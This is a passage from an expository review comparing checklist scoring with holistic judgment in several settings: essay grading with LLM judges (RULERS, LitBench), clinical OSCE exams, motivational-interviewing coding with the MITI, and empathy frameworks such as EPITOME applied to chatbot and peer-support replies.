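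The coarse scales may have reduced agreement. The printed scale for creative content offered only 0 or 10 points, so two readers with slightly different opinions could give scores ten points apart.

There are other reasons to treat the result as a case study. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and while scoring they guessed who had written each essay. Their guesses could have affected their scores for creativity and phrasing. There were two student essays at each school level, so one unusually good or bad essay could change the averages a lot. Even so, all three readers gave the students the lowest average total, so the preference for the models' essays under this rubric doesn't come from one reader.

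### Twenty items from a holistic form

A holistic grading form can also be turned into a checklist. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RULERS that does this in three steps. For student essays, it started with a form that describes each grade from 1 to 6 in a paragraph. A 4, for example, requires "adequate mastery", with adequate evidence and generally good organization.

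First, a language model divides the form into four traits: the position the essay takes, its evidence, its organization and its language. The model then writes 20 checklist items, each assigned to a trait, and a rule for what the judge must cite for each item. For example, the judge must quote a sentence for "states a clear position" and point to a paragraph for the order of the reasons. The method then uses the same list for every essay.

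In the second step, a language model scores each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if partly present or 2 if clearly present. A program checks that the quotations occur in the essay, divides the points for each trait by the maximum and converts the result to the grading scale. If a trait has five items and they score 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the essay gets 6 of 10 points for that trait, which becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

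One student's essay urged readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a relief program that sent people overseas after the Second World War. The essay got 2 for stating a position but only 1 for explaining how its evidence supported that position. It also got 1 for overall flow, because it had an introduction, reasons and a conclusion, but its progression was formulaic. Its four trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3.

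The trait scores average 3.5, but the final grade was 4, the same as the human grade. The difference comes from the third step, in which a formula fitted to 200 human-graded essays converts the trait scores, the essay's length and measures of the judge's confidence into a grade. The formula includes products of these values, so the effect of one can depend on another. It also adjusts the spread of grades to match that of the human grades.

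Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with asking for one overall score and with CheckEval, a method that uses an ordinary checklist. They also gave both alternatives the same kind of adjustment from 200 examples. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, was as follows:

| Method | Student essays | English learners' essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
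| Overall score | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Overall score, adjusted | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Checklist | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Checklist, adjusted | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

After adjustment, the ordinary checklist does about as well as one overall score, so splitting the judgment into items doesn't seem to improve scoring by itself. RULERS does much better on essays but barely better on summaries. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the ordinary checklist beat RULERS on summaries even without adjustment.

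Part of RULERS' advantage on essays may come from length. Its formula used the essay's length, while the adjustment for the other methods used only their final scores. Longer student essays tend to get higher grades, so a fair test would let all three methods use length. Checking quotations seems to have mattered less. Without it, agreement on student essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68, a drop smaller than its margin of error.

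Quotations also can't settle how well an essay does on tone, creativity and overall flow, which are the hardest qualities to score. For these, RULERS requires a short diagnosis of the whole text, supported by a few passages. The program can confirm that the passages appear in the essay, but not that they make it creative.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

Student essays at least have an assigned task, such as defending a position. For fiction, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Art or Artifice?*, wrote 14 yes-or-no tests with the help of creative writing experts. They adapted four headings from the psychologist E. Paul Torrance's tests of creative thinking:

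- Fluency has five tests, covering pacing, the balance of scene and summary, literary language, the ending, and whether the story makes sense as a whole.
- Flexibility has three, on perspective, emotion and structure.
- Originality has three, on theme, thought and form.
- Elaboration has three, on setting, characters and subtext.

Ten experts applied the tests to 48 stories written by professional authors or by language models available in 2023. The professionals' stories passed roughly three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories, depending on the model. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests and more closely on how many tests a story passed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had language models apply the tests, but no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

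These tests are atomic only in form. One is whether the ending feels natural and earned, which a reader can't decide without judging how the ending fits everything before it. The list shows an expert where to look, as Isenberg thought a critic's remarks do, but the expert still needs taste to judge the story. The models' failure suggests that the wording of the tests didn't give them that taste, although much newer models might do better. The sample compares published professionals with early models, so the large difference in their total scores doesn't show that the tests could rank two good stories.

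### Predicting which story readers prefer

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used readers' votes instead of a list of qualities. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like. The researchers took 2,480 pairs of stories with the same prompt and asked language models which story in each pair was better. In each pair, the story readers preferred had clearly more votes even though it was posted later, so its lead didn't come from being online longer. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that readers preferred the longer story only half the time.

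Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, chose the readers' favorite in 73% of pairs. The smallest models did so in 58% to 60%, and guessing would be right in 50%. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these results don't show how well current ones would do.

Training on 43,827 other pairs raised the accuracy of much smaller models to 78%. When the researchers trained such a model to write out its reasons before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%. The drop shows that plausible reasons can be a poor guide to what readers liked. It doesn't prove that analyzing a story always makes judgments worse, because the reasons the model was trained on came from GPT-4.1.

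A simpler model comes closer to a checklist. Fein and colleagues had a program find 32 features that distinguished stories in a pair, and another model described them in words. Stories with introspective narrators, witty dialogue or comments on their own telling tended to win, while those with long explanations of an invented world tended to lose. A weighted sum of the features picked the favorite in 61.2% of pairs, better than chance but far below the trained models' 78%. A better list might close some of the gap, since nobody chose these features for their literary importance.

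The trained models had learned the taste of one group of readers, and it didn't carry over well. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people in the United States and Britain to compare the stories that a trained model ranked best and worst. People preferred the story it had ranked best only 56.4% of the time. On a benchmark from *Art or Artifice?*, the model was right in 68 of 144 comparisons, or 47%, no better than guessing. Taste may not be the only reason, because the model was trained on stories by people, so the kind of writing had changed as well as the readers.

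### Error or taste

Two readers may score a story differently because one was tired or because they want different things from it. More readers or clearer instructions can reduce error, but if readers have different tastes, the average of their scores is only a compromise between them.

Researchers can separate random error from individual preference by asking people to grade the same texts again some weeks later. A reader who gives the same grade both times and still disagrees with everyone else has a stable preference. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error and individual preference combined, so their total doesn't show how much was preference. The five groups of readers they found are better evidence that preference played a part, because random errors wouldn't make readers fall into groups. Some judgments of creative work vary less,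 however. Fein and colleagues cite classic research by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked prose and poetry.

Disagreement among readers limits how well any score can match one reader's grades. Suppose a checklist perfectly measured what Diederich's readers had in common, and each reader's departures from that shared judgment were unrelated to the others'. The checklist would correlate only √0.31 = 0.56 with one reader's grades, but almost perfectly with the average of all 53. A checklist that predicts one person's ratings poorly may therefore still capture everything that readers agree on.

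The same limit applies to an overall judgment. If 60% of readers consistently prefer a story with a twist and 40% prefer a quieter one, a judge who always picks the twist agrees with the majority every time and with individual readers 60% of the time. The judge could do better only by knowing whose taste to predict. A separate checklist for each group of readers could help, but in Diederich's data even five checklists would have left more than half of the variation in grades unexplained.

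## Empathy and skill in clinical exams and counseling sessions

A medical school has to resolve disagreements between its examiners because it must decide which students are fit to treat patients. Most schools use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of timed stations. A candidate might interview a standardized patient, a person trained to play a patient, at one station and examine a shoulder at the next. The examiner at each station marks a checklist, gives a global rating of the whole performance, or does both.

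Researchers can use OSCEs to compare two ways of scoring the same performance. The researchers also know how much training each candidate has had, which gives them a rough, independent check on whether scores rise with skill.

### Experienced doctors with low checklist scores

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 experienced family physicians. Each interviewed two standardized patients for 15 minutes. An examiner used a yes-or-no checklist to mark what the interview covered and a global rating to judge how well the person conducted it. The experienced physicians got the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

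The usual explanation is that experts skip steps. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) suggests that checklists reward thoroughness, which is how novices approach a problem, while experts can be very accurate without being thorough. For example, a student who has no idea what is wrong with a patient may ask about sleep, appetite, mood and alcohol and earn a point for each, while an experienced physician may suspect depression after two answers and stop asking.

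Hodges and colleagues' results give this explanation little direct support. The participants named a diagnosis two minutes into each interview and again at the end. If the physicians left out questions because they already knew the answer, they should have been right more often, especially after two minutes. All three groups became more accurate by the end, with no significant differences between them. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a modest advantage for the physicians. The two scores may also have diverged because the checklist covered the content of the interview, while the rating covered how the person conducted it.

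Surgeons have less freedom to skip steps. Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgical residents who performed procedures on models at eight stations. One surgeon at each station filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while a second gave only a global rating. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, so they did track experience. Adding the first surgeon's global ratings raised the figure to 71%. The second surgeons' ratings were about as reliable as the first surgeons' and as closely related to training, so filling in a checklist first didn't improve the global ratings.

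Checklist scores can correlate weakly with examiners' global ratings even when the checklist leaves out unimportant steps that experts may skip. Dankbaar and colleagues studied a checklist that covered only critical decisions, such as recognizing a blocked airway. Examiners used it to assess 144 Dutch residents who were about to start work in emergency departments, and the scores correlated only 0.19 with the same examiners' global ratings. This may be partly because the test was too easy. In three of the four cases, residents made more than 90% of the decisions correctly and on time, which left little variation to compare.

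### How far examiners agree

In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) tested 96 medical students at the same eight stations. Examiners marked 39 students on detailed checklists and gave the other 57 a single global rating at each station, so that the checklists would not influence the global ratings. The two methods were equally reliable, both between examiners and between stations, and their scores had similar correlations with a multiple-choice test.

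Ilgen and colleagues came to a slightly different result in a 2015 review of 45 studies with 1,819 learners. Sherbino, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, gives these average reliabilities from the review:

| Consistency between | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Items at a station | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Examiners agreed about equally well using checklists or global ratings, but global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next. That could mean that global ratings capture a general ability, or that examiners respond to something else a candidate brings to every station, such as a confident manner. Many global scales have several broad items, and the 0.92 between those items may partly be a halo effect.

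The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76 in the review. However, 44 of the 45 studies tested technical skills in fields such as surgery and endoscopy, and only three tested skills such as communication or leadership. Ilgen and colleagues also excluded studies with standardized patients. The correlation is therefore good evidence about technical skills such as stitching a wound, but very weak evidence about comforting a patient.

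Communication seems to be harder to score by any method. For Dankbaar and colleagues' study, eight examiners watched videos of 22 of the residents and marked them again. The table gives the agreement between single examiners, as an intraclass correlation, and the number of examiners needed for a reliability of 0.80:

| Score | Agreement | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global rating | 0.50 | 4 |
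| Six ratings of clinical skill | 0.49 | 4 |
| Checklist, done in time | 0.39 | 5 |
| Checklist, done correctly | 0.30 | 13 |
| Three ratings of communication | 0.27 | 13 |

The examiners said afterward that they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. The easy cases may also have lowered the checklist's figures. The communication items were broad ratings, such as how effectively the resident communicated with the patient, so their low figure is not evidence against breaking communication into smaller parts. Dankbaar and colleagues suggest that examiners have had less training in judging communication.

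There is little evidence on whether smaller parts would help. Cömert, Zill and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Communication Skills of Medical Students in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCE)*, found 12 studies of eight scales that examiners use only to rate communication. The scales had 4 to 36 items, and three had no definition of good communication. Most of the studies used poor methods.

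### Stations where the scores disagree

A high correlation over a whole exam can hide disagreement about individual students. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, examined years of results from a British medical school, where the examiner at each station gives both scores. These are the results for 230 students at one station:

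| | Clear fail | Borderline | Clear pass or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the checklist | 0 | 26 | 166 |
| Failed on the checklist | 7 | 22 | 9 |

Pell and colleagues count the 26 and the 9 as disagreements, a total of 35 students, or 15%. That is a little harsh, because a borderline grade doesn't contradict a pass. No student with a clear fail grade passed on the checklist, so only the nine in the bottom right corner, or 4%, got plainly contradictory results.

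To find stations where examiners lean in one direction, Pell and colleagues use this measure:

PM = (b − c)² / (M × N)

Here b is the number of students who passed on the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner, and c is the number who failed on the checklist but got a clear pass. N is the number of students, and M is the share of disagreement a school considers reasonable, set at 10%. For this station the result is (26 − 9)² / (0.1 × 230) = 12.6, and Pell and colleagues recommend investigating any station that reaches 4. If b and c were both 50, the result would be zero, even though many more scores would conflict.

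At this station, examiners were reluctant to give a clear pass to students who had enough checklist points. Pell and colleagues think this often happens because of unsafe or unprofessional behavior that isn't on the checklist. The opposite mismatch was more common at another station, where 25 students failed on the checklist despite a clear pass from the examiner and only 8 had the reverse result. Over four years, about 15% to 20% of stations had a serious mismatch of some kind. The school's final-year checklists covered only key features, so trivial items probably don't fully explain the mismatches.

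A mismatch between the checklist score and the global grade doesn't show which is wrong. The checklist may omit something important, or the examiner may be rewarding something irrelevant. The two scores also aren't independent, since the same examiner gives both and the school used the global grades to set the checklist's pass mark.

*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two kinds of score for 93 students at 20 stations in Saudi Arabia. The variation the scores shared ranged from 35% to 87% across stations. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98%, so there was hardly any variation to share. The five history-taking stations ranged from 40% to 85%, which suggests that a station's design matters at least as much as the kind of skill it tests.

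In Rwanda, Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026) compared checklist scores with global ratings for 36 final-year students at 15 stations. Their *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* reports a correlation of 0.92 between the students' overall results. At single stations the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.87. The overall figure is higher because averaging 15 stations evens out many disagreements. Examiners failed six of the 540 performances on the global rating and none on the checklist. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that global ratings detect weak performances that checklists miss. That may be right, but the study had no third measure to confirm that the six performances were weak.

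These two exams and the British one all tested communication together with diagnosis, treatment and practical procedures, so their results can't show how well a checklist measures a doctor's manner.

### Counting what counselors say

Research on counseling addresses that question more directly. In motivational interviewing, a counselor helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as heavy drinking. To judge how well a counselor does this, researchers use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which *From Persuasion to Partnership* describes as the most widely used standard. A coder listens to 20 minutes of a recorded session, gives global ratings and counts certain kinds of remarks.

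*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) uses four global ratings from 1 to 5: empathy, partnership, and how the counselor handles the client's arguments for change and those against it. Coders start from 3 and move up or down according to an "all-at-once judgment", which Moyers and colleagues say can't always be separated into elements.

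Empathy here covers only the effort to understand the client's point of view, and coders have to ignore warmth, sympathy and support. A counselor who often misinterprets the client gets a 2, while a 5 requires understanding what the client means but hasn't said.

The behavior counts cover ten kinds of remarks, including questions, affirmations and attempts to persuade. Two of the ten are reflections, in which the counselor restates something the client has just said. A simple reflection adds little, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis. If a client complains about a relative's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one.

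Experienced coders give the global ratings and count remarks in a single pass. Beginners may listen twice, first for the ratings and then for the counts, because stopping the recording to count can spoil their overall impression. Some research teams always use two passes, as in *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation*.

Counting still takes some judgment. If a counselor says cardiac rehabilitation is the best choice "for most people in your situation", the coder counts it as information, but if the counselor says "for you", the coder counts it as persuasion. Moyers and colleagues give rules for doubtful cases, such as requiring coders to call a reflection simple if they can't decide whether it is simple or complex.

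### Whether a reflection was apt

A count of reflections doesn't show whether they were good. In one of Moyers and colleagues' examples, a client's mother wants to stay independent, but she phones four times a day with trivial questions and gets angry when the client gives advice. Moyers and colleagues give "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" as a complex reflection. If another counselor said, "You're afraid she can't cope on her own anymore," that would also add meaning and so count as a complex reflection. One client might be relieved that somebody has finally noticed the fear, while another might answer that the mother copes well and that the phone calls are the problem.

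The count is the same for both clients. If the counselor makes eight remarks of this kind and asks four questions, each session has two reflections per question, and all the reflections are complex. That met the threshold for "competency" on both measures in an earlier version of the MITI, even if one client felt understood and the other spent the session correcting the counselor. The global rating for empathy is meant to distinguish these two sessions.

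The content of a reflection also matters. A counselor can use many reflections, affirmations and open questions to draw out a client's reasons for not changing. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to rate such a session low for its handling of arguments against change, even though each of those techniques normally counts in the counselor's favor. A checklist could handle this by counting reflections of arguments for and against change separately. An item for apt reflections would be much harder to write, because a coder would have to understand the client at least as well as the counselor does to apply it.

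### Reliability of counts and ratings

Counts should have an advantage in reliability, since two people can agree that a counselor asked a question without agreeing on whether it was a good one. Noble, Godfrey and colleagues (2018), in *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention assessed from recordings*, had two raters code 22 sessions from a weight-loss trial in London. They used an earlier version of the MITI, with slightly different categories. These are some of the intraclass correlations:

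| Measure | Type | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Count | 0.86 |
| Simple reflections | Count | 0.83 |
| Keeping to the topic of weight | Global | 0.83 |
| Complex reflections | Count | 0.63 |
| Open questions | Count | 0.53 |
| Empathy | Global | 0.53 |
| Remarks that go against the method | Count | 0.37 |
| Collaboration | Global | 0.37 |

The counts were generally more reliable, but both types included reliable and unreliable measures. Raters agreed no better on the number of open questions than on empathy. These figures are for the average of two raters. By the formula for averaging essay readers, a single rater would have a reliability of about 0.71 for simple reflections and 0.36 for empathy. All of these estimates are rough because there were only 22 sessions, and the data on empathy are consistent with no agreement at all.

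The same two raters agreed much better about empathy when they used a different scale. On a form for rating the relationship between therapist and client, their reliability was 0.79 for empathy and 0.81 for warmth, both overall ratings from 1 to 7. The difference could be due to chance or to the extra practice the raters had with each form. Either way, a low figure on one form doesn't prove that people can't agree about empathy.

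Other teams have had mixed results. In the trial reported in *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, researchers used the MITI to judge group sessions. They dropped all five global ratings because raters disagreed too much, and relied on the counts. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) reports a reliability of 0.60 for empathy in sessions with drug and alcohol counselors.

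Researchers can make a checklist more reliable by removing the items that raters disagree about. Noble and colleagues also wrote a checklist of what the advisors in the weight-loss trial were supposed to do in each session. At first, raters scored most items as not done, partly done or completely done, which took some account of quality. The researchers then switched to done or not done. They removed items with agreement below 70%, as well as items that raters couldn't judge from the recordings, such as whether the advisor showed acceptance of the participant or used analogies the participant found meaningful. Agreement rose from 82% to 90%. The revised checklist still included measuring the participant's waist and giving general encouragement, but it no longer included some of the items closest to tone.

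### Predicting empathy ratings from words

Global ratings of empathy are partly predictable from a counselor's words. Xiao and colleagues trained a program on 200 counseling sessions to estimate how likely each short sequence of words was in high-empathy and low-empathy sessions. Its scores for counselors it hadn't been trained on correlated 0.71 with human ratings when it used human transcripts, and 0.65 when it used automatic transcripts with a word error rate of about 45%. The sessions all had clearly high or low ratings, so the program would probably do worse on average ones.

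Phrases such as "it sounds like" and "what I'm hearing" were typical of high empathy. Phrases typical of low empathy included "please answer the", "using card a" and "past twelve months", which suggests that some of those counselors were reading out a questionnaire. A counselor who is doing that is probably not showing much empathy, so these phrases are useful signs. But they are index variables, like sentence length in a readability formula. Counselors who started every remark with "it sounds like" might raise their scores without understanding their clients any better.

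The MITI's counts could become targets in the same way, because trainers use them for feedback and employers may use them in hiring. *From Persuasion to Partnership* points out that the proficiency thresholds come from expert consensus, not from research on which levels help clients. A counselor who asks too many questions can improve the ratio of reflections to questions by turning some of the questions into statements. "Are you having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants?" counts as a question, but it would count as a complex reflection if it began with "You are" instead of "Are you."

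### Client outcomes

Whether clients change their behavior is a measure of counseling that doesn't depend on the coder. In the weight-loss study, 11 of the 22 participants lost at least 5% of their weight. Noble and colleagues found no significant difference between their sessions and those of the other 11 in the shares of open questions and complex reflections, the overall rating of the motivational interviewing, or the rating of the relationship. A comparison this small would miss all but very large differences.

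Larger reviews haven't identified a clearly better approach either. *A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome*, which covers 19 studies with a total sample of 2,614, starts from the observation that motivational interviewing works in many settings but that studies have had less success linking its results to what happens in sessions.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, tested two possible links. The technical explanation is that recommended techniques lead clients to talk in favor of change, and that this talk leads to change. The relational explanation is that clients respond to empathy and the rest of the relationship, which coders usually measure with global ratings. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarizes the results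 of a meta-analysis of both:

- Counselors who used more of the recommended techniques had clients who talked much more in favor of change. But these clients also talked more against it.
- When the techniques made up a larger share of what the counselor did, the client's talk leaned toward change, but only slightly.
- The amount of talk in favor of change didn't predict whether clients changed their behavior. Its share of all the talk for and against change did.
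- There was no support for the relational explanation.

The counts thus did better than the global ratings, but mainly at predicting what clients said during the session. Their link to behavior is indirect and depends on a small correlation. The first result also shows a weakness of raw counts, because more reflections went with more talk of every kind, perhaps only because some sessions were livelier or had more talkative clients.

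Low reliability can't explain much of the global ratings' failure. As with the essay readers, random disagreement multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If empathy's true correlation with outcomes were 0.20, a rating with a reliability of 0.53 would still correlate with them at 0.20 × √0.53 = 0.15, and a count with a reliability of 0.83 would correlate at 0.18. A more serious problem is that counselors adapt to their clients. If they try hardest to understand the clients who are least willing to change, empathy could help and still have no correlation with success.

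Behavior change also tests whether empathy works, which is a different question from whether a rating measures empathy. In interviews, participants in the London weight-loss trial said they most valued their relationship with the advisor. Asking clients whether they felt understood would test an empathy rating more directly than measuring their weight.

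## Empathy in chatbot replies

Expressed empathy is what a reader can find in the words of a reply, such as a remark that shows an understanding of the other person's feelings. It differs from perceived empathy, which is how far the recipient feels understood or cared for. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) measures expressed empathy. The study used replies to people in distress on online forums, and asking those people for ratings would have been difficult and ethically risky.

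### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

Sharma and colleagues' framework, EPITOME, divides expressed empathy into three components. Each scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. Their examples are replies to someone who has written "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

| Component | What it covers | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
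| Interpretations | Understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Interest in what the post left out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The reply "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. What happened?" therefore scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 6. Replies that only give advice or information score 0, so telling the person to breathe out slowly would score nothing, though it might be more useful at that moment.

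EPITOME ranks the two messages about Ruth in the same order as the four-item checklist did. The formulaic one scores about 4, because it says the writer is sorry and that this must be a painful time. The kitchen message names no feelings and asks no questions, so it scores 1 at most. But EPITOME was designed for strangers on a forum, and an old friend can show understanding in other ways.

Trained crowdworkers labeled about 10,000 replies, and a model trained on their labels scored 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a peer-support network. Replies with strong empathy generally got 45% more likes from the original poster. Strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, presumably because people answer questions. A total score therefore predicts likes better if it subtracts explorations from the other two components than if it adds them.

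Sharma and colleagues also gave three people feedback based on EPITOME, which raised their average score from 0.8 to 3.0. One rewrite turned "Try mindful meditation which can control anxiety" into a longer message that expressed sympathy and asked whether the person had considered meditation. Sharma and colleagues count that question as an exploration, although the same suggestion had earned no points as a statement. They measured only the score, so the people who had posted might not have preferred the new versions.

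### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested EPITOME and three other frameworks on 200 conversations, 50 for each. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another tried to offer support. Three communication experts, all co-authors, answered the frameworks' 21 questions, as did crowdworkers and language models. The table shows agreement on some of the questions, measured by weighted kappa. The first column of figures gives the median agreement across the three pairs of experts, and the second gives the agreement between the experts' median rating and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

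| Question | Between experts | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explores feelings and experiences (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Expresses warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME's interpretations) | 0.29 | 0.59 |

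Kumar and colleagues attribute the high figures to visible markers. A rater can point to a question or a piece of advice, just as coders can count a counselor's questions. Interpretations have no such marker. For example, "being alone is difficult" might show real understanding or only repeat what the person said.

The 0.29 needs careful interpretation, though, because agreement within the three pairs of experts was 0.26, 0.29 and 0.62. Two experts agreed fairly well, and the third differed from both. They had only a brief overview of each framework, and training might have resolved the difference. Visible markers also can't explain every result in the table. "Would make the person feel understood" has no such markers, yet the experts agreed on it twice as well as on interpretations.

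Crowdworkers' ratings were further from the experts', with a median agreement of 0.33. When one supporter said that "we all wish things were different", the experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings by treating the trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the feelings, a third that it showed understanding and a fourth that it encouraged the person to say more.

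For one framework, Perceived Empathy, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received, answering six questions such as whether they felt understood or accepted. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients at 0.33 and experts at only 0.11. The experts agreed with one another at 0.55 to 0.65 on the same questions, so their ratings were consistent but did not match what the recipients had felt.

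Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both be generous raters. Kappa counts a constant difference in generosity as disagreement, so the experts might rank replies more like the recipients do than a kappa of 0.11 implies. However, if a developer wants to know whether people felt understood, stricter ratings from specialists don't make the recipients' answers wrong.

### Nine questions with nearly the same answer

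Perceived Empathy has nine questions, and the experts' answers to eight of them overlapped heavily. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the answers to one question that the answers to the other questions can predict. For eight of the nine questions the factor was above 10, which means the other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation. The total of the nine scores contains little more information than a single overall rating.

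The overlap could be a halo effect, or the questions could all measure one quality. Six of them ask whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen, and it is hard to imagine a reply that makes someone feel accepted but not affirmed.

Kumar and colleagues report no such overlap for EPITOME or for Lend an Ear, a framework that covers specific behaviors such as giving unsolicited advice. The same experts rated those conversations, so they could distinguish between questions about different things. This favors the second explanation for most of Perceived Empathy. But two of its nine questions cover practical advice and the effort put into the reply, and at least one of these must be among the eight. A halo effect is more plausible there and for another framework, Empathetic Dialogues, where ratings of empathy, relevance and fluency all overlapped to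 the same degree.

A better test would give each question to a different rater. If the scores still rose and fell together, the cause would have to be something in the replies, because no rater's overall impression could affect the answers to more than one question.

### Adding up the components

In a second study, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) compared a sum of components with people's overall choices. A language model rated conversations from 1 to 5 on the six Lend an Ear behaviors, and the researchers combined the ratings with equal weights:

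score = (encouraging elaboration + validating emotions + showing understanding) − (advice + self-focus + dismissing emotions)

The researchers then showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which one in each pair had better empathic communication. When the scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than guessing. That rose to 73% for a five-point gap and 93% for a ten-point gap. The total score is therefore good at identifying the better conversation when the difference is large, but useless when it is small.

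The researchers also had a language model compare whole conversations and turned its choices into a ranking. That ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with people's ranking, compared with 0.75 for the sum of the six ratings. The comparison somewhat favors the overall judgments, because the researchers chose the 150 conversations to cover the full range of the model's own ranking. Both figures rely on the judgments of outside observers, because a language model played the person in trouble and nobody could report having felt understood.

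The supporters were people, and a language model coached some of them on the same six behaviors. Coaching raised their scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to people's choices gives about 58% for a 2.9-point gap. The coaching probably improved the conversations, but by less than the rise in scores suggests.

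The supporters' reports of how much empathy they generally felt for others predicted almost none of the variation in their scores. After their conversations, 87% of them said they had shown a good deal of understanding, but by the language model's ratings only 9% had.

A study of customer service looked at smaller features. For Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, raters examined one message from each of about 2,000 conversations and marked whether it contained each of 16 intents, such as apologizing. They also rated four aspects of perceived empathy, as well as satisfaction with the whole conversation, from 1 to 5. These are some average ratings for messages with and without an intent:

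| Intent | Sympathy: with / without | Helpfulness: with / without | Satisfaction: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing sympathy | 3.48 / 3.04 | 3.87 / 3.86 | 3.82 / 3.74 |
| Apologizing | 3.12 / 3.07 | 3.84 / 3.87 | 3.69 / 3.75 |
| Explaining | 3.03 / 3.08 | 4.07 / 3.86 | 4.00 / 3.73 |
| Making an excuse | 3.08 / 3.07 | 3.78 / 3.87 | 3.56 / 3.75 |

Messages that expressed sympathy seemed more sympathetic but hardly more helpful, and the small difference in satisfaction could be due to chance. Across all the conversations, satisfaction correlated more strongly with helpfulness (0.58) than with sympathy (0.10). A checklist of expressions of sympathy would capture one aspect of perceived empathy but miss most of what made these conversations satisfying.

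Explanations were associated with higher satisfaction and excuses with lower, which fits the late-parcel example, though the raters had to judge which was which. They also had to imagine the customer's reaction. The same people marked the intents and rated satisfaction, so a halo effect may have strengthened these associations.

### A well-liked template

Language models are good at producing the features these frameworks measure. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies that three language models and freelance writers with a background in psychology wrote to 101 Reddit posts. On average, readers rated the models' replies 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the freelance writers' replies 3.71.

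The researchers then marked where each reply used any of ten tactics, including paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience. The models usually began with paraphrase and validation, in either order, then moved on to advice and information. An invented example is "It sounds like you've been carrying this alone, and it makes sense that you're exhausted. It might help to tell your sister." A longer version of this template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and, where it matched, covered 81% to 92% of the reply. People's replies varied more, and 17% described a similar experience, compared with none of the models' replies.

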